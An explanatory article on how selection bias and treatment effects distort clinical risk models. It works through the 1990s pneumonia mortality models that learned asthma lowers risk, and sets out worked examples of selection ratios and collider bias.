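# Clinical risk models trained without the sickest or the non-hospitalized patients: how selection bias distorts predicted risk

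## What is a clinical risk model, and which patients are missing from its data?

A clinical risk model is a formula or a learned program that estimates a patient's probability of a bad outcome, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use these models when they must act before knowing how an illness will progress. A common example is deciding whether to admit a patient with pneumonia or send them home.

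The simplest pneumonia models fit on an index card. NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England, recommends one called CRB65. It gives one point each for confusion, fast breathing (30 breaths a minute or more), low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A score of 0 means a risk of death within 30 days below 1%, a score of 1 or 2 means 1% to 10%, and a score of 3 or 4 means more than 10%. NICE advises doctors to consider hospital care for patients who score 2 or more and home care for those who score 0. Some machine learning models, by contrast, have hundreds of inputs and no equation that a doctor could read. There are also a great many models. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline on how to report them, reports at least 731 studies on COVID-19 models alone in the first year of the pandemic.

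A model's inputs are called predictors, and the event it predicts is called the outcome. Training means fitting the model to the records of past patients whose outcomes are known. Developers usually set some of these records aside before training, as held-out data, and test the finished model on them. This is an internal validation, because the held-out patients come from the same population as the rest. An external validation tests the model on patients from another place, period or setting, but those patients may still differ from the people the model is meant for. In *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) found nine models whose developers had also validated them externally, and six of these had been tested on patients who did not represent the intended population.

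One of the two most important performance measures here is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher predicted risk than a random patient without it. For example, if five patients have predicted risks of 40%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 1%, and the patients at 40% and 10% die, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with a survivor. The patient at 40% ranks above all three survivors, and the patient at 10% ranks above two of them. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the model tends to rank patients without the outcome above patients with it.

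Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and the observed frequency of the outcome. Judging it requires many patients. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death for each of 200 people. The model is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them die, but if 40 die, it has understated their risk by half.

A model can rank patients well and still predict risks that are badly wrong. If every prediction in the example were divided by 100, the order of the patients and the AUC of 0.83 would not change, but the 200 people would have a predicted risk of 0.1% and look safe to send home. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, make this point with a real model for ovarian tumours that has an AUC of 0.91. Dividing its predictions by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but put a woman who almost certainly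 had cancer below the threshold for advanced surgery.

### Target population, study population and selection

The target population is all the patients on whom the model will be used. The study population is the patients whose records the developers used to build and test it. Selection is whatever determines whether a patient enters the study population, with S=1 for patients who are included and S=0 for those left out.

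Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, illustrate this with a heart disease model meant for the whole United States. The data come from a single hospital, so S=1 for people who attended that hospital and S=0 for everyone else in the country. Income, education and disability each make attendance more or less likely but don't determine it. Selection bias is the error that arises when the included patients differ from those left out in ways related to the outcome.

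Which patients are missing from a dataset depends on the decision the model is meant to support. A complete file of pneumonia inpatients includes everyone relevant to deciding which inpatients need intensive care, but it lacks most of the patients relevant to a family doctor deciding whom to send to hospital. According to NICE's *Pneumonia in adults*, an older guideline, between 22% and 42% of the patients in whom British family doctors diagnose pneumonia go into hospital. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) set out to help physicians decide whom to hospitalize when they were unsure how ill a patient was, but it derived its well-known rule from 14,199 patients who were all in hospital already. It then checked the rule on 38,039 more inpatients and on a cohort of 2,287 that included outpatients.

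### How patients go missing

Some people die before they reach a hospital, for example from a heart attack, and a model trained only on hospital admissions leaves them out. *Population based absolute and relative survival to 1 year*, which followed heart attack patients in England and Wales, notes that only death records, not hospital systems, can identify people who die on the way. *Contributions of event rates, pre-hospital deaths, and deaths following hospitalisation* linked hospital and death records for England from 2015 to 2018, so it could separate heart attack deaths that followed a recent admission from those with no admission at all.

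Many patients with mild illness never enter hospital because nobody thinks they need to. *Population-based cohort study of outpatients with pneumonia* followed such a group. Within 30 days, 35 of them (about 1%) had died and 249 (8%) had been admitted to hospital. The authors found this surprisingly high for patients whom doctors regard as low risk, but the death rate is still far below the 5% to 14% given for admitted patients in the older NICE guideline. Hospital records of pneumonia can therefore lack both the people who died too soon and those who were never ill enough to be admitted.

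Patients who reach the hospital can still be missing from the data because they were transferred. If emergency doctors send the worst cases straight to intensive care, a data set that starts on the general ward will not contain them. Moves between hospitals have the same effect. *Predictors of Length of Stay, Rehospitalization and Mortality in Community-Acquired Pneumonia Patients* reports only one death during the first hospital stay, and attributes this to excluding everyone who went to palliative care or directly to another hospital. For comparison, *Early post-discharge mortality in CAP* cites German data on more than 16,000 pneumonia inpatients, of whom 17.2% died in hospital.

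Researchers also exclude some patients deliberately through their study criteria. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Length of Stay for General Surgery Patients*, a review, found two models whose developers had left out patients they deemed "more complex" or "higher risk". The reviewers added that the stays of the remaining, healthier patients are probably easier to predict, so the exclusion may well have made the results look better. *Prediction models and risk scores in different types of heart failure* names the exclusion of high-risk patients as the main source of bias in the study populations it assessed. Criteria that don't mention severity can also exclude sicker patients. For example, some studies leave out X-rays from portable machines, and *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* points out that the patients who need those machines are likely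 to be sicker.

Sometimes patients' outcomes are still unknown when researchers stop collecting data. Wynants and colleagues found several early COVID-19 models whose developers had excluded everyone still in hospital. Suppose a hospital has admitted 100 patients, and by the closing date 10 have died, 20 have gone home and 70 are still in hospital. Without the 70, the death rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. If 7 of the 70 die later, the true rate is 17%, so excluding them makes the disease look deadlier than it is. The share of patients who died ranged from 8% to 59% across the COVID-19 mortality studies, and Wynants and colleagues attributed part of that spread to these exclusions.

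Other patients are in the records but never had the test that would reveal the outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses hospital data in which a laboratory result exists only if a clinician ordered the test within a set window after admission. Outcomes known only for patients on whom someone decided to act are called selective labels. Because the untested patients had no results, the researchers could not measure how far their estimates of the model's error were from the truth.

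The last route leaves the patient in the data but omits the death. If a hospital stops recording at discharge, it counts a patient who dies at home a week later as a survivor. Physician's Weekly reported an analysis by Mark Metersky and colleagues of 21,223 pneumonia inpatients on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people. Within 30 days of admission, 12.1% had died, and 47.6% of those deaths came after discharge. Records that ended at discharge would have shown a death rate of about 6.3%. In Britain, *Primary care consultations after hospitalisation for pneumonia* counted 3,446 deaths among 56,396 patients (6.1%) during 30 days of follow-up after discharge. This is probably the easiest of these gaps to close, because linking the records to the death register is enough.

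### Three cases of selection

The harm from a gap in the data depends on what determines which patients are included. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that the computer scientist Zadrozny introduced to machine learning. Three situations from it matter most for risk models.

Selection may be unrelated to anything about the patient, as when a server fault wipes a random third of the files. The developers then have fewer records and less precise estimates, but the loss doesn't systematically raise or lower the predicted risks.

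Selection may instead depend only on recorded predictors. Suppose that 20 of 100 pneumonia patients over 80 will die, and that a hospital short of beds admits half of the patients over 80 by lottery. About 10 of the 50 admitted will die, so the risk for patients over 80 is still 20%, and a model that includes age as a predictor can learn it correctly. Chauhan and colleagues nevertheless count this as selection bias, and even as the most important kind in practice, because the study population has a different mix of patients from the target population. The dispute is partly about what "selection bias" means, since the risk for a patient with given recorded values has not changed.

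This kind of selection is mostly harmless if some conditions hold. If the hospital admits nobody over 80, the model can only extrapolate to those patients, so Liu and colleagues assume that every kind of patient has some chance of inclusion. A formula too simple for the true pattern will fit the common patients at the expense of the rare ones. The AUC can also change with the mix of patients. Analysts can often correct the mix by inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to included patients of kinds that were less likely to be included.

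Selection is harmful when it depends on the outcome itself or on severity that nobody recorded. Suppose that, among the same 100 patients over 80, an experienced doctor recognises 10 of the 20 who will die by their colour or breathing and sends them to another hospital. Of the 90 who remain, 10 die, so the recorded risk is 11% when the true risk is 20%. Ten times as many records from the same hospital would only give the wrong figure more precisely. When two things both affect selection, the loss of patients can also distort the association between those two things among the patients who remain, which epidemiologists call collider bias. The harm is milder if selection depends only on the outcome, because every patient's odds of death then change by the same factor, which affects the model's calibration but not its ranking of patients.

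Hospital records can hold all four CRB65 items and still miss some of the reasons patients were admitted, because NICE tells doctors to combine the score with clinical judgement. Doctors are to weigh frailty, the safety of the patient's home and the patient's wishes, and to consider hospital for people who cannot take medicines by mouth. Much of this is never recorded as structured data, and some of it, especially frailty, directly affects who dies. It therefore seems safer to presume that clinical records have the harmful kind of selection, which depends on unrecorded predictors of death, until someone shows otherwise.

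### Patients who are present but whose risk was lowered by treatment

A second problem distorts predicted risk in a similar way even when no patients are missing from the data. For pneumonia patients in hospital, NICE uses a five-item version of the score, CURB65, and advises doctors to consider inpatient care for those who score 3 or more, with referral to critical care where appropriate. Patients with severe disease also get two antibiotics, while those with milder disease get one. The recorded deaths among these patients therefore occurred despite that care.

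Suppose that 30 out of 100 such patients would die if sent home, but all are treated in hospital and 15 die. Every patient is in the data, every outcome is correct, and the recorded risk is 15%. That figure is right for patients who will receive the same care, but it is half the risk that a doctor needs to know when deciding whether a patient can safely go home. No patients are missing, so developers need information about treatment to correct it. *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, the 2015 forerunner of the TRIPOD+AI guideline, already asked authors to describe the treatments that patients received, where relevant, but a description does not show what would have happened without them.

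Both problems can affect the same patient. A patient who goes straight to intensive care receives treatment that lowers the risk of death, and may also be missing from the general ward's data. Either cause could produce a low recorded risk in a group that doctors consider vulnerable. This is the difficulty with the pneumonia models of the 1990s that rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others.

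## Why did pneumonia models learn that asthma lowers the risk of death?

In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Hospital care was expensive, and patients with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. The group, called the Cost-Effective Health-Care project, wanted a model that a doctor could consult when unsure whether to admit someone, ideally one simple enough to work out on paper. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) described a version made of if-then rules. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) then compared eight kinds of model, including neural networks and logistic regression,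 which converts a weighted sum of the predictors into a probability.

Every patient in their data had been hospitalized. The records came from a database that the company MediQual compiled mainly to compare hospitals' death rates, adjusted for how ill their patients were. It covered 772,000 patients admitted to 78 hospitals in 23 US states between July 1987 and December 1988. From these, the researchers selected the 14,199 adults whose main diagnosis was pneumonia and who had come from home or a nursing home. The well-known rule in *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* is based on the same inpatients.

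The project excluded 346 patients who had been in hospital during the previous week and 131 with AIDS or HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes and a different outlook. It also excluded patients transferred from another acute hospital, and counted only the first pneumonia stay for each patient. None of these criteria excluded patients for being too ill or for going to intensive care.

Patients counted as survivors if they left the hospital alive, whether they went home or to another hospital, or if they were still in the hospital after 60 days. A patient who was transferred and died at the second hospital was therefore recorded as a survivor at the first, and the second hospital's record of the death was left out because the data excluded incoming transfers. By this definition, 1,091 of the 9,847 patients in the training set (11.1%) and 451 of the 4,352 in the held-out test set (10.4%)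 died.

### How well the models predicted death in hospital

A model's usefulness depended on how many patients it could label low risk and how many of those died. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to this. The most accurate set of rules that Ambrosino and colleagues list classified 90% of the test patients correctly, but only because it labelled nearly everyone low risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. To get safer rules, the researchers made the program count a missed death as many times worse than a false alarm. When a missed death counted as 30 times worse, the rules labelled 1,521 patients (35%) low risk, and 15 of them (1%) died, a rate the project's doctors considered acceptable.

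Cooper and colleagues (1997) judged their eight models by how many of the patients each ranked safest had died. Seven of the models could identify the safest 10% of test patients, about 435 people, and at most two of those patients died. Among the safest 30%, fewer than 1.5% died. At every level up to 60%, the eight models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Confirming a difference this small between logistic regression and another model would have taken about 450,000 patients on average. The neural network improved little after about 3,000 training cases, so more inpatients of the same kind would probably not have helped.

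### Would patients who did well in hospital do well at home?

Ambrosino and colleagues noted that rules learned from inpatients can only predict the risk of dying in hospital, so they named their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" instead of "treat at home" and "admit". Both papers state that using the rules to send people home requires assuming that an inpatient with a very low risk of death would also have a very low risk at home.

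The assumption fails when hospital care kept the risk low. If ten out of 100 patients would have died at home, but oxygen and intravenous antibiotics save nine of them, the recorded risk of death is 1%, the same as for patients whose risk is 1% whether they are at home or in the hospital.

Cooper and colleagues wrote that the ideal data for testing the assumption would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical because it would send home some severely ill people who would have done better in hospital. They suggested randomizing the doctors instead. Some doctors would see the model's prediction before deciding where to treat a patient and others would not, and the trial would compare deaths, complications and the number of patients treated at home between the two groups.

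Meanwhile, the project planned to use data from the Pneumonia Patient Outcomes Research Team (PORT) study, which followed patients in Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, Nova Scotia, between 1991 and 1994, including people treated at home. PORT had its own selection problem because it enrolled only 2,287 of the 4,002 eligible patients (57%).

The prediction rule sorts patients into five risk classes. In the first PORT results, death rates within each class did not differ significantly among the original inpatients, a second group of inpatients and the PORT patients. Of the 1,575 PORT patients in the three lowest classes, seven died (0.4%), and only four of those deaths were related to pneumonia. However, doctors had decided which of these patients went home. If they admitted the most worrying patients in each class, the low death rates reflect both the rule and the doctors' judgement, and we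 can't tell how safe the rule would be alone.

Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on 1,601 of the PORT patients and tested them on the other 686. The models predicted a "dire outcome", defined as death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock. The researchers chose this outcome because doctors worry about more than death when they decide whom to admit. It also counts patients who survive respiratory failure because of intensive care, so successful treatment hides less of the risk.

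Their best model, a neural network, would have sent 394 of the test patients home, and five of these (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors actually sent 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. On these figures, the model could have kept many more people out of hospital without doing more harm. The researchers estimated that this could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States.

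But doctors had admitted 132 of the 394 patients whom the model would have sent home, and nobody knows how those 132 would have done at home. Cooper and colleagues (2005) assumed that these patients' outcomes would have been the same, but the paper's figures give some reason to doubt this. Of the 280 patients whom doctors treated at home, five had dire outcomes. The model would have admitted 18 of the 280, including three of those five. The other 262, whom the model would also have sent home, had two dire outcomes (0.8%). The model's 394 patients had five dire outcomes in total, so the other three must have occurred among the 132 whom doctors had admitted (2.3%).

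These numbers are tiny, and the hospital stay may have caused some of the complications or led to their detection. Still, the doctors seem to have noticed something about the 132 that the model's 196 variables did not capture. The 18 patients are evidence in the other direction, since one in six had a dire outcome after a doctor judged home care good enough.

The best support for the assumption is a controlled trial with 1,743 pneumonia patients, cited by Cooper and colleagues, in which giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial resembles the one proposed in the 1997 paper, and it makes the assumption fairly credible for low-risk patients overall. But the average result could be good even if the assumption failed badly for a small group.

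### The asthma rule

The project became famous because of a small group of patients, those with asthma. The two papers from the 1990s only list asthma among the predictors and don't report the asthma finding. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, published in 2015 by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, is the source of that finding. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project and co-wrote the 1997 comparison.

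According to Caruana and colleagues, a rule-learning program produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. The rule correctly described the training data, though it contradicted medical expectation. Their explanation is that pneumonia patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that rated patients with asthma as low risk could have led doctors to send them home without the care that had lowered their risk.

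The asthma rule also affected which model the project chose. The neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers assumed that they had learned the same pattern as the rule learner. The researchers knew how to repair that, but they worried that nobody could read the networks to find out what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The project therefore decided to go forward only with models that people could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the researchers could see the weight and change it by hand.

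Choosing logistic regression over the neural network probably sacrificed less accuracy than is often thought. Caruana and colleagues give an AUC of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on one data set, but a gap of only about 0.02 on the 14,199 inpatients. The large gap seems to come from the PORT data, for which Cooper and colleagues (2005) report almost identical figures, 0.863 and 0.774. In that study, the AUC of the logistic regression oddly fell from 0.829 with 800 training patients to 0.774 with 1,601, perhaps because of how the researchers selected its variables. The network's advantage over the better version is less than 0.04.

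Caruana and colleagues then trained a newer kind of readable model on the old inpatient data, using the same training and test patients. The model adds up a separate curve for each predictor, plus a few terms for pairs of predictors, and a doctor can inspect each one. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees and is hard to read. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. The pattern has now appeared with three very different methods, so there is little doubt that it was in these records, though the explanation for it is much less certain.

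The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected a similar cause: such patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. Researchers on the 1990s project had readable models but noticed neither pattern. Evidently, someone also has to check the right term and find it suspicious.

Later data on chronic lung disease leave the same question open. *A Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of Pneumonia* counted hospital deaths among pneumonia patients in southwest Missouri. Of 1,730 who also had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 16.5% died, compared with 18.6% of 2,684 without it. These are raw death rates and their confidence intervals overlap, so they don't show that the disease lowers the risk. But the death rate was not higher among patients with the disease, although one would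 expect a serious lung disease to raise it.

### Was it intensive care, or milder pneumonia?

The data included patients with asthma. Asthma was one of the 46 predictors, and no program could learn that it lowers the risk of death without records of patients who had it. Patients who went directly to intensive care were also included, since they were hospital patients and no exclusion criterion removed them. If Caruana and colleagues are right, the models learned the asthma rule because treatment lowered the risk of patients who were in the data.

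However, they show no data on intensive care, and none of the 46 predictors records it. Another possible explanation is that the missing patients are people without asthma. Doctors may be quicker to admit people with asthma, even for mild infections that others would recover from at home. The hospital's asthma patients would then include many who were never likely to die. The model could allow for this if its predictors fully captured how ill each patient was, but they probably didn't. Adding patients treated at home to the data would help if this explanation is right. It would help much less if intensive care was the cause, because the asthma patients' low death rate would still depend on treatment they would not get at home.

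In a large American sample, patients with asthma entered intensive care less often than others, which is evidence against intensive care as the reason for their lower risk of death. Cleveland Clinic's *Asthma associated with decreased sepsis related mortality* covers patients in hospital in 2012 with pneumonia, a urinary infection or a skin infection, of whom 23,386 had asthma and 203,603 did not. After adjustment for age, sex and other factors, the odds of admission to intensive care were 20% lower with asthma (odds ratio 0.80, 95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.99). Patients with asthma also had shorter and cheaper stays, which is hard to reconcile with unusually aggressive treatment.

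Yet far fewer of the patients with asthma died. Medical Xpress' *Protective association identified for asthma against sepsis* (2017), on the same research, gives an adjusted odds ratio of 0.41 for death in hospital. If a patient without asthma had a 10% risk of death, a similar patient with asthma would have a risk of about 4.4%. The reduction was significant for each type of infection separately, including pneumonia.

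This is the strongest evidence against the intensive care explanation, but it is not conclusive for the Pittsburgh data. Doctors may have been more alarmed by asthma in 1987 than in 2012, and the figure for intensive care combines all three infections. The one study from nearer the time, *Impact of Asthma on the Severity of Serious Pneumococcal Disease* (Dhillon, Yawn and colleagues, 2011), covered residents of Rochester, Minnesota, who had serious infections with pneumococcus, a common cause of pneumonia, between 1964 and 1983. It found no significant difference in the use of intensive care between patients with and without asthma, but it is too small to help because only 11 of the patients had asthma.

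Comparing patients who were all in intensive care is another way to test the explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* compared patients with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 27 of 125 patients with stable asthma had died (21.6%), compared with 801 of 2,327 without asthma (34.4%). Easier access to intensive care can't explain that gap, because everyone in the study was already there. But doctors may have moved people with asthma into intensive care at an earlier stage of illness, which could have lowered their death rate. Among the 17 patients who were having an acute asthma attack, six died (35.3%), about the same rate as among patients without asthma.

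The direct evidence for milder pneumonia is weaker. People with asthma are hospitalized with pneumonia more often. *Asthma and treatment with inhaled corticosteroids* followed about 7,300 adults from 2000 to 2010, and 26 of the 587 with asthma (4.4%) were hospitalized with pneumonia, compared with about 1.4% of the others. The association held after adjustment for other risk factors. Doctors admitting people with asthma more readily could explain the difference, but so could asthma making pneumonia more common or more severe. Telling these explanations apart would require counting the pneumonia patients who stayed at home.

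One cohort of pneumonia patients fits neither explanation well. *Severity and outcomes of community acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found no survival advantage. Patients with asthma resembled other patients clinically on arrival and had similar outcomes. They were also younger, 57 on average compared with 66. But only 139 of the 4,079 patients had asthma. At the 11% death rate in the Pittsburgh data, about 15 of them would have died, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The evidence from COVID-19 is similarly unclear. *Assessment of the Association of COPD and Asthma with In-Hospital Mortality* combined seven studies with 10,136 patients and found an odds ratio of 0.87 for death with asthma (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.10).

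Hospital record-keeping may also explain the pattern. In the 2012 data, patients with other atopic (allergic) conditions, such as eczema and hay fever, had about the same reduction in risk as those with asthma, even though hay fever doesn't send people to intensive care. Perhaps something about allergic people, or the drugs they take, does protect them. Or perhaps staff record asthma and hay fever when a patient can talk and has few other problems, but leave them out when the patient is dying.

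The Pittsburgh data were vulnerable to the same error. MediQual's records did not distinguish normal findings from those missing from the notes, so patients with no mention of asthma in their notes were counted as not having it. If the sickest patients were often too ill to give a history, some deaths among people with asthma were counted in the group without it. This is conjecture, but such misclassification would make asthma look protective even if doctors admitted and treated everyone alike.

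Researchers could have tested some of this with the PORT data. The data recorded whether patients had asthma, whether asthma had put them in intensive care during the past year, where they were treated for pneumonia, and why any of them went to intensive care. Cooper and colleagues (2005) give no separate results for asthma, but one hint is that asthma is missing from all three of their models that used only a selected set of predictors. These were the logistic regression with 102 predictors, a simple Bayesian model with 46, and a set of rules with 22.

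This suggests that asthma did not strongly predict a good outcome once the data included patients treated at home and counted rescues in intensive care as bad outcomes. It is unclear which of those two changes mattered. The finding may not mean much, because if asthma was as rare as in the cohort that Terraneo and colleagues studied, only about 54 of the 1,601 training patients had it.

Intensive care is probably not the whole explanation, and it may not be the main one. Caruana and colleagues write that people with asthma have a "much higher risk" outside hospital, but they give no figures. The explanation matters to a doctor deciding whether to send a patient with asthma home. If intensive care saved these patients, their risk at home is far higher than the recorded risk. If they were admitted with milder pneumonia, their risk is about the same as that of other equally ill patients. If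 asthma or its treatment really protects people, the rule was partly right, and reversing its sign by hand would introduce a new error.

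## How does leaving patients out create a false association?

If doctors admitted people with asthma for milder pneumonia than they did other people, asthma could look protective in hospital records even if it had no effect on the risk of death. A short formula shows how this happens, and two invented examples show how large the error can be. In both examples, being in the data doesn't change a patient's risk of death, so the error comes entirely from missing patients, not from treatment.

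### The selection formula

Let x stand for a patient's recorded predictors, such as age and asthma. Y=1 means that the patient dies, Y=0 that the patient survives, and S=1 that the patient is in the data. Developers want P(Y=1 | x), the probability of death given x. Their records give them only P(Y=1 | x, S=1), the probability of death given x among the included patients. Bayes' rule, the standard law for reversing a conditional probability, links the two:

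P(Y=1 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, Y=1) × P(Y=1 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

For survivors it gives:

P(Y=0 | x, S=1) = P(S=1 | x, Y=0) × P(Y=0 | x) / P(S=1 | x)

Dividing the equation for deaths by the equation for survivors cancels P(S=1 | x). It also turns the probabilities of death into odds, meaning the probability of death divided by the probability of survival:

odds(Y=1 | x, S=1) = odds(Y=1 | x) × P(S=1 | x, Y=1) / P(S=1 | x, Y=0)

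*A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* (Kundu, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) uses the same relationship in logarithmic form. The fraction at the end is the selection ratio, which compares the chance that a patient who will die enters the data with the chance that a survivor with the same predictors does.

In the earlier example, a doctor sends away 10 of the 20 patients over age 80 who will die. The data include half of the patients who die and all 80 survivors, so the selection ratio is 0.5. Multiplying the true odds of death, 0.25 (20 to 80), by this ratio gives recorded odds of 0.125, which correspond to a risk of 11%.

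A selection ratio of 1 causes no distortion, however many patients are missing. The hospital that admitted half of its patients over 80 by lottery has a ratio of 1, because the lottery was as likely to pick patients who would die as patients who would survive.

If the ratio differs from 1 but is the same for every patient, only calibration is affected. For example, a ratio of 0.5 turns a risk of 2% into 1%. In a logistic regression, only the constant term is wrong. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, describe a clinic that sees everyone with confirmed or suspected rheumatoid arthritis. In the clinic's records, 50% of patients with gout also have rheumatoid arthritis, when the true figure is 1%. But the figure is equally inflated for patients without gout, so the records correctly show no association between the two diseases.

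Leaving patients out distorts associations when the ratio of the inclusion probability for patients who die to that for patients who survive varies with the predictors, x. The odds of death in the data then change more for some patients than for others, and a predictor's association with death can weaken, disappear or reverse. If the ratio falls steeply enough as true risk rises, the model can even rank high-risk patients below low-risk ones. This is a particular danger when doctors choose whom to test.

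Kundu and colleagues worked out which weights in a logistic regression are wrong when the outcome influences inclusion. If no predictor influences inclusion, only the constant term is wrong. If one predictor does, perhaps through insurance coverage, its weight is wrong too, but the other predictors' weights are still right. However, their outcome is a disease that a patient may already have at selection. In a model that predicts death, the outcome comes after admission and can't influence it, so the two must be linked through something earlier, such as unrecorded severity. In that case, a predictor's weight can be wrong even if the predictor played no part in selection.

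### Example A: the sickest patients are removed

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 patients have some risk factor, and that 40% of them are severely ill, compared with 10% of the others. With or without the factor, 30% of severely ill patients and 2% of mildly ill patients die. The factor therefore raises the risk of death only by making severe illness more common.

Doctors know this, so they readily transfer severely ill patients who have the factor. As a result, 90% of those patients never appear in the data, compared with 20% of severely ill patients without it. Nobody records severity as a predictor.

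| | With the factor | Without the factor |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Severe cases | 400 | 900 |
| Deaths | 132 | 432 |
| True risk of death | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| Severe cases left in the data | 40 | 720 |
| All patients left in the data | 640 | 8,820 |
| Deaths left in the data | 24 | 378 |
| Recorded risk of death | 3.75% | 4.29% |

The factor nearly triples the true risk, but in the records it looks slightly protective. The selection formula gives the same result. Among patients with the factor, the data include 18% of those who die and 71% of those who survive, so the selection ratio is 0.26. Among patients without it, the figures are 87.5% and 98.5%, and the ratio is 0.89. The recorded risk is too low in both groups, but the error is far larger for patients with the factor, who are at higher risk.

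A reversal like this takes very unequal selection. If 20% of the severe cases without the factor are missing, more than about 87% of those with it must be missing before the factor looks protective. If doctors remove the same share of severe cases from both groups, the association weakens but can't reverse. Removing half leaves recorded risks of 9.0% with the factor and 3.5% without it, and removing 90% leaves 3.75% and 2.3%. If every severe case is removed, both groups have a recorded risk of 2%, and the factor looks harmless.

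So removing the sickest patients probably more often makes dangerous factors look less dangerous than they are. A rule that removes severe cases is enough to cause this, even if patients with the factor receive no special treatment.

Recording severity would solve most of the problem. Among the patients who remain in the data, 30% of severe cases and 2% of mild cases still die, no matter how many severe cases are left out. A model that includes severity as a predictor could estimate both rates, unless the data contained no severe cases.

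### Example B: only admitted patients are recorded

Example A doesn't fit the Pittsburgh pneumonia data, because no rule excluded patients for being too ill. Those data may instead be missing mildly ill patients who stayed at home.

In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people with pneumonia, 10% have asthma. The infection is severe in 10% of people, whether or not they have asthma. Severe infection kills 20% of patients and mild infection kills 0.5%, wherever they are treated. Hospitals admit 90% of severe cases, 40% of mild cases with asthma, because doctors worry about asthma, and 5% of other mild cases.

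| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| People with pneumonia | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| Severe cases | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Deaths | 245 | 2,205 |
| True risk of death | 2.45% | 2.45% |
| Severe cases admitted | 900 | 8,100 |
| Mild cases admitted | 3,600 | 4,050 |
| Deaths among admitted patients | 198 | 1,640 |
| Recorded risk of death | 4.4% | 13.5% |

Asthma has no effect on the risk of death here, but admitted patients with asthma die only a third as often as those without it. This is because only 20% of admitted patients with asthma have a severe infection, compared with 67% of those without asthma.

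Both recorded risks are too high this time, since severe cases are overrepresented in hospital, but correcting the average can make the predicted risk for patients with asthma too low. Suppose the developers learn that the true death rate among all pneumonia patients is 2.45%, and multiply everyone's odds by the same factor until the average prediction matches. The predicted risk is then about 2.6% without asthma and 0.8% with it. The prediction for patients with asthma is now a third of their true risk, and below the 1% that NICE gives for its lowest-risk group.

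The size of the error depends heavily on how much more often hospitals admit mild cases with asthma than other mild cases. If they admitted 20% of mild cases with asthma instead of 40%, the recorded risk with asthma would be 7.0%. If they admitted 10%, it would be 10.3%. If they admitted 5%, the same share as for other mild cases, it would be 13.5% and the false association would disappear.

Recording a sign of severity does not necessarily remove the false association. Suppose that 80% of patients with severe illness and 10% of those with mild illness breathe fast, that the data include breathing rate, and that doctors respond only to severity and asthma. Among admitted patients who breathe fast, the risk is 13.5% with asthma and 18.9% without. Among those who breathe normally, it is 1.5% with asthma and 6.5% without. Asthma still looks protective in both groups because breathing rate is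 an imperfect sign of severity. The pneumonia models had dozens of predictors, which together would have captured severity better than a single sign, but nobody knows how much better.

The figures of 4.4% and 13.5% are correct for patients already in hospital and mislead only when applied to people at home. Epidemiologists are usually more critical of such associations. *Collider stratification bias II* (Banack, Mayeda and colleagues, 2024) states that such associations do not describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced the data. This is also true of Example B, since asthma doesn't protect anyone, whether or not they are in hospital.

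### Berkson's argument about hospital records

Epidemiologists often draw such situations as diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. In Example B, asthma and severity each have an arrow to admission, and severity also has an arrow to death. Admission is a collider because two arrows point to it. Asthma and severity are unrelated among all people with pneumonia, but they become associated when we look only at admitted patients. Because severity affects the risk of death, asthma also becomes associated with death among those patients.

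*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees one coin showing tails knows the other is heads. In the same way, a patient in hospital with pneumonia but no asthma is probably there because the infection is severe.

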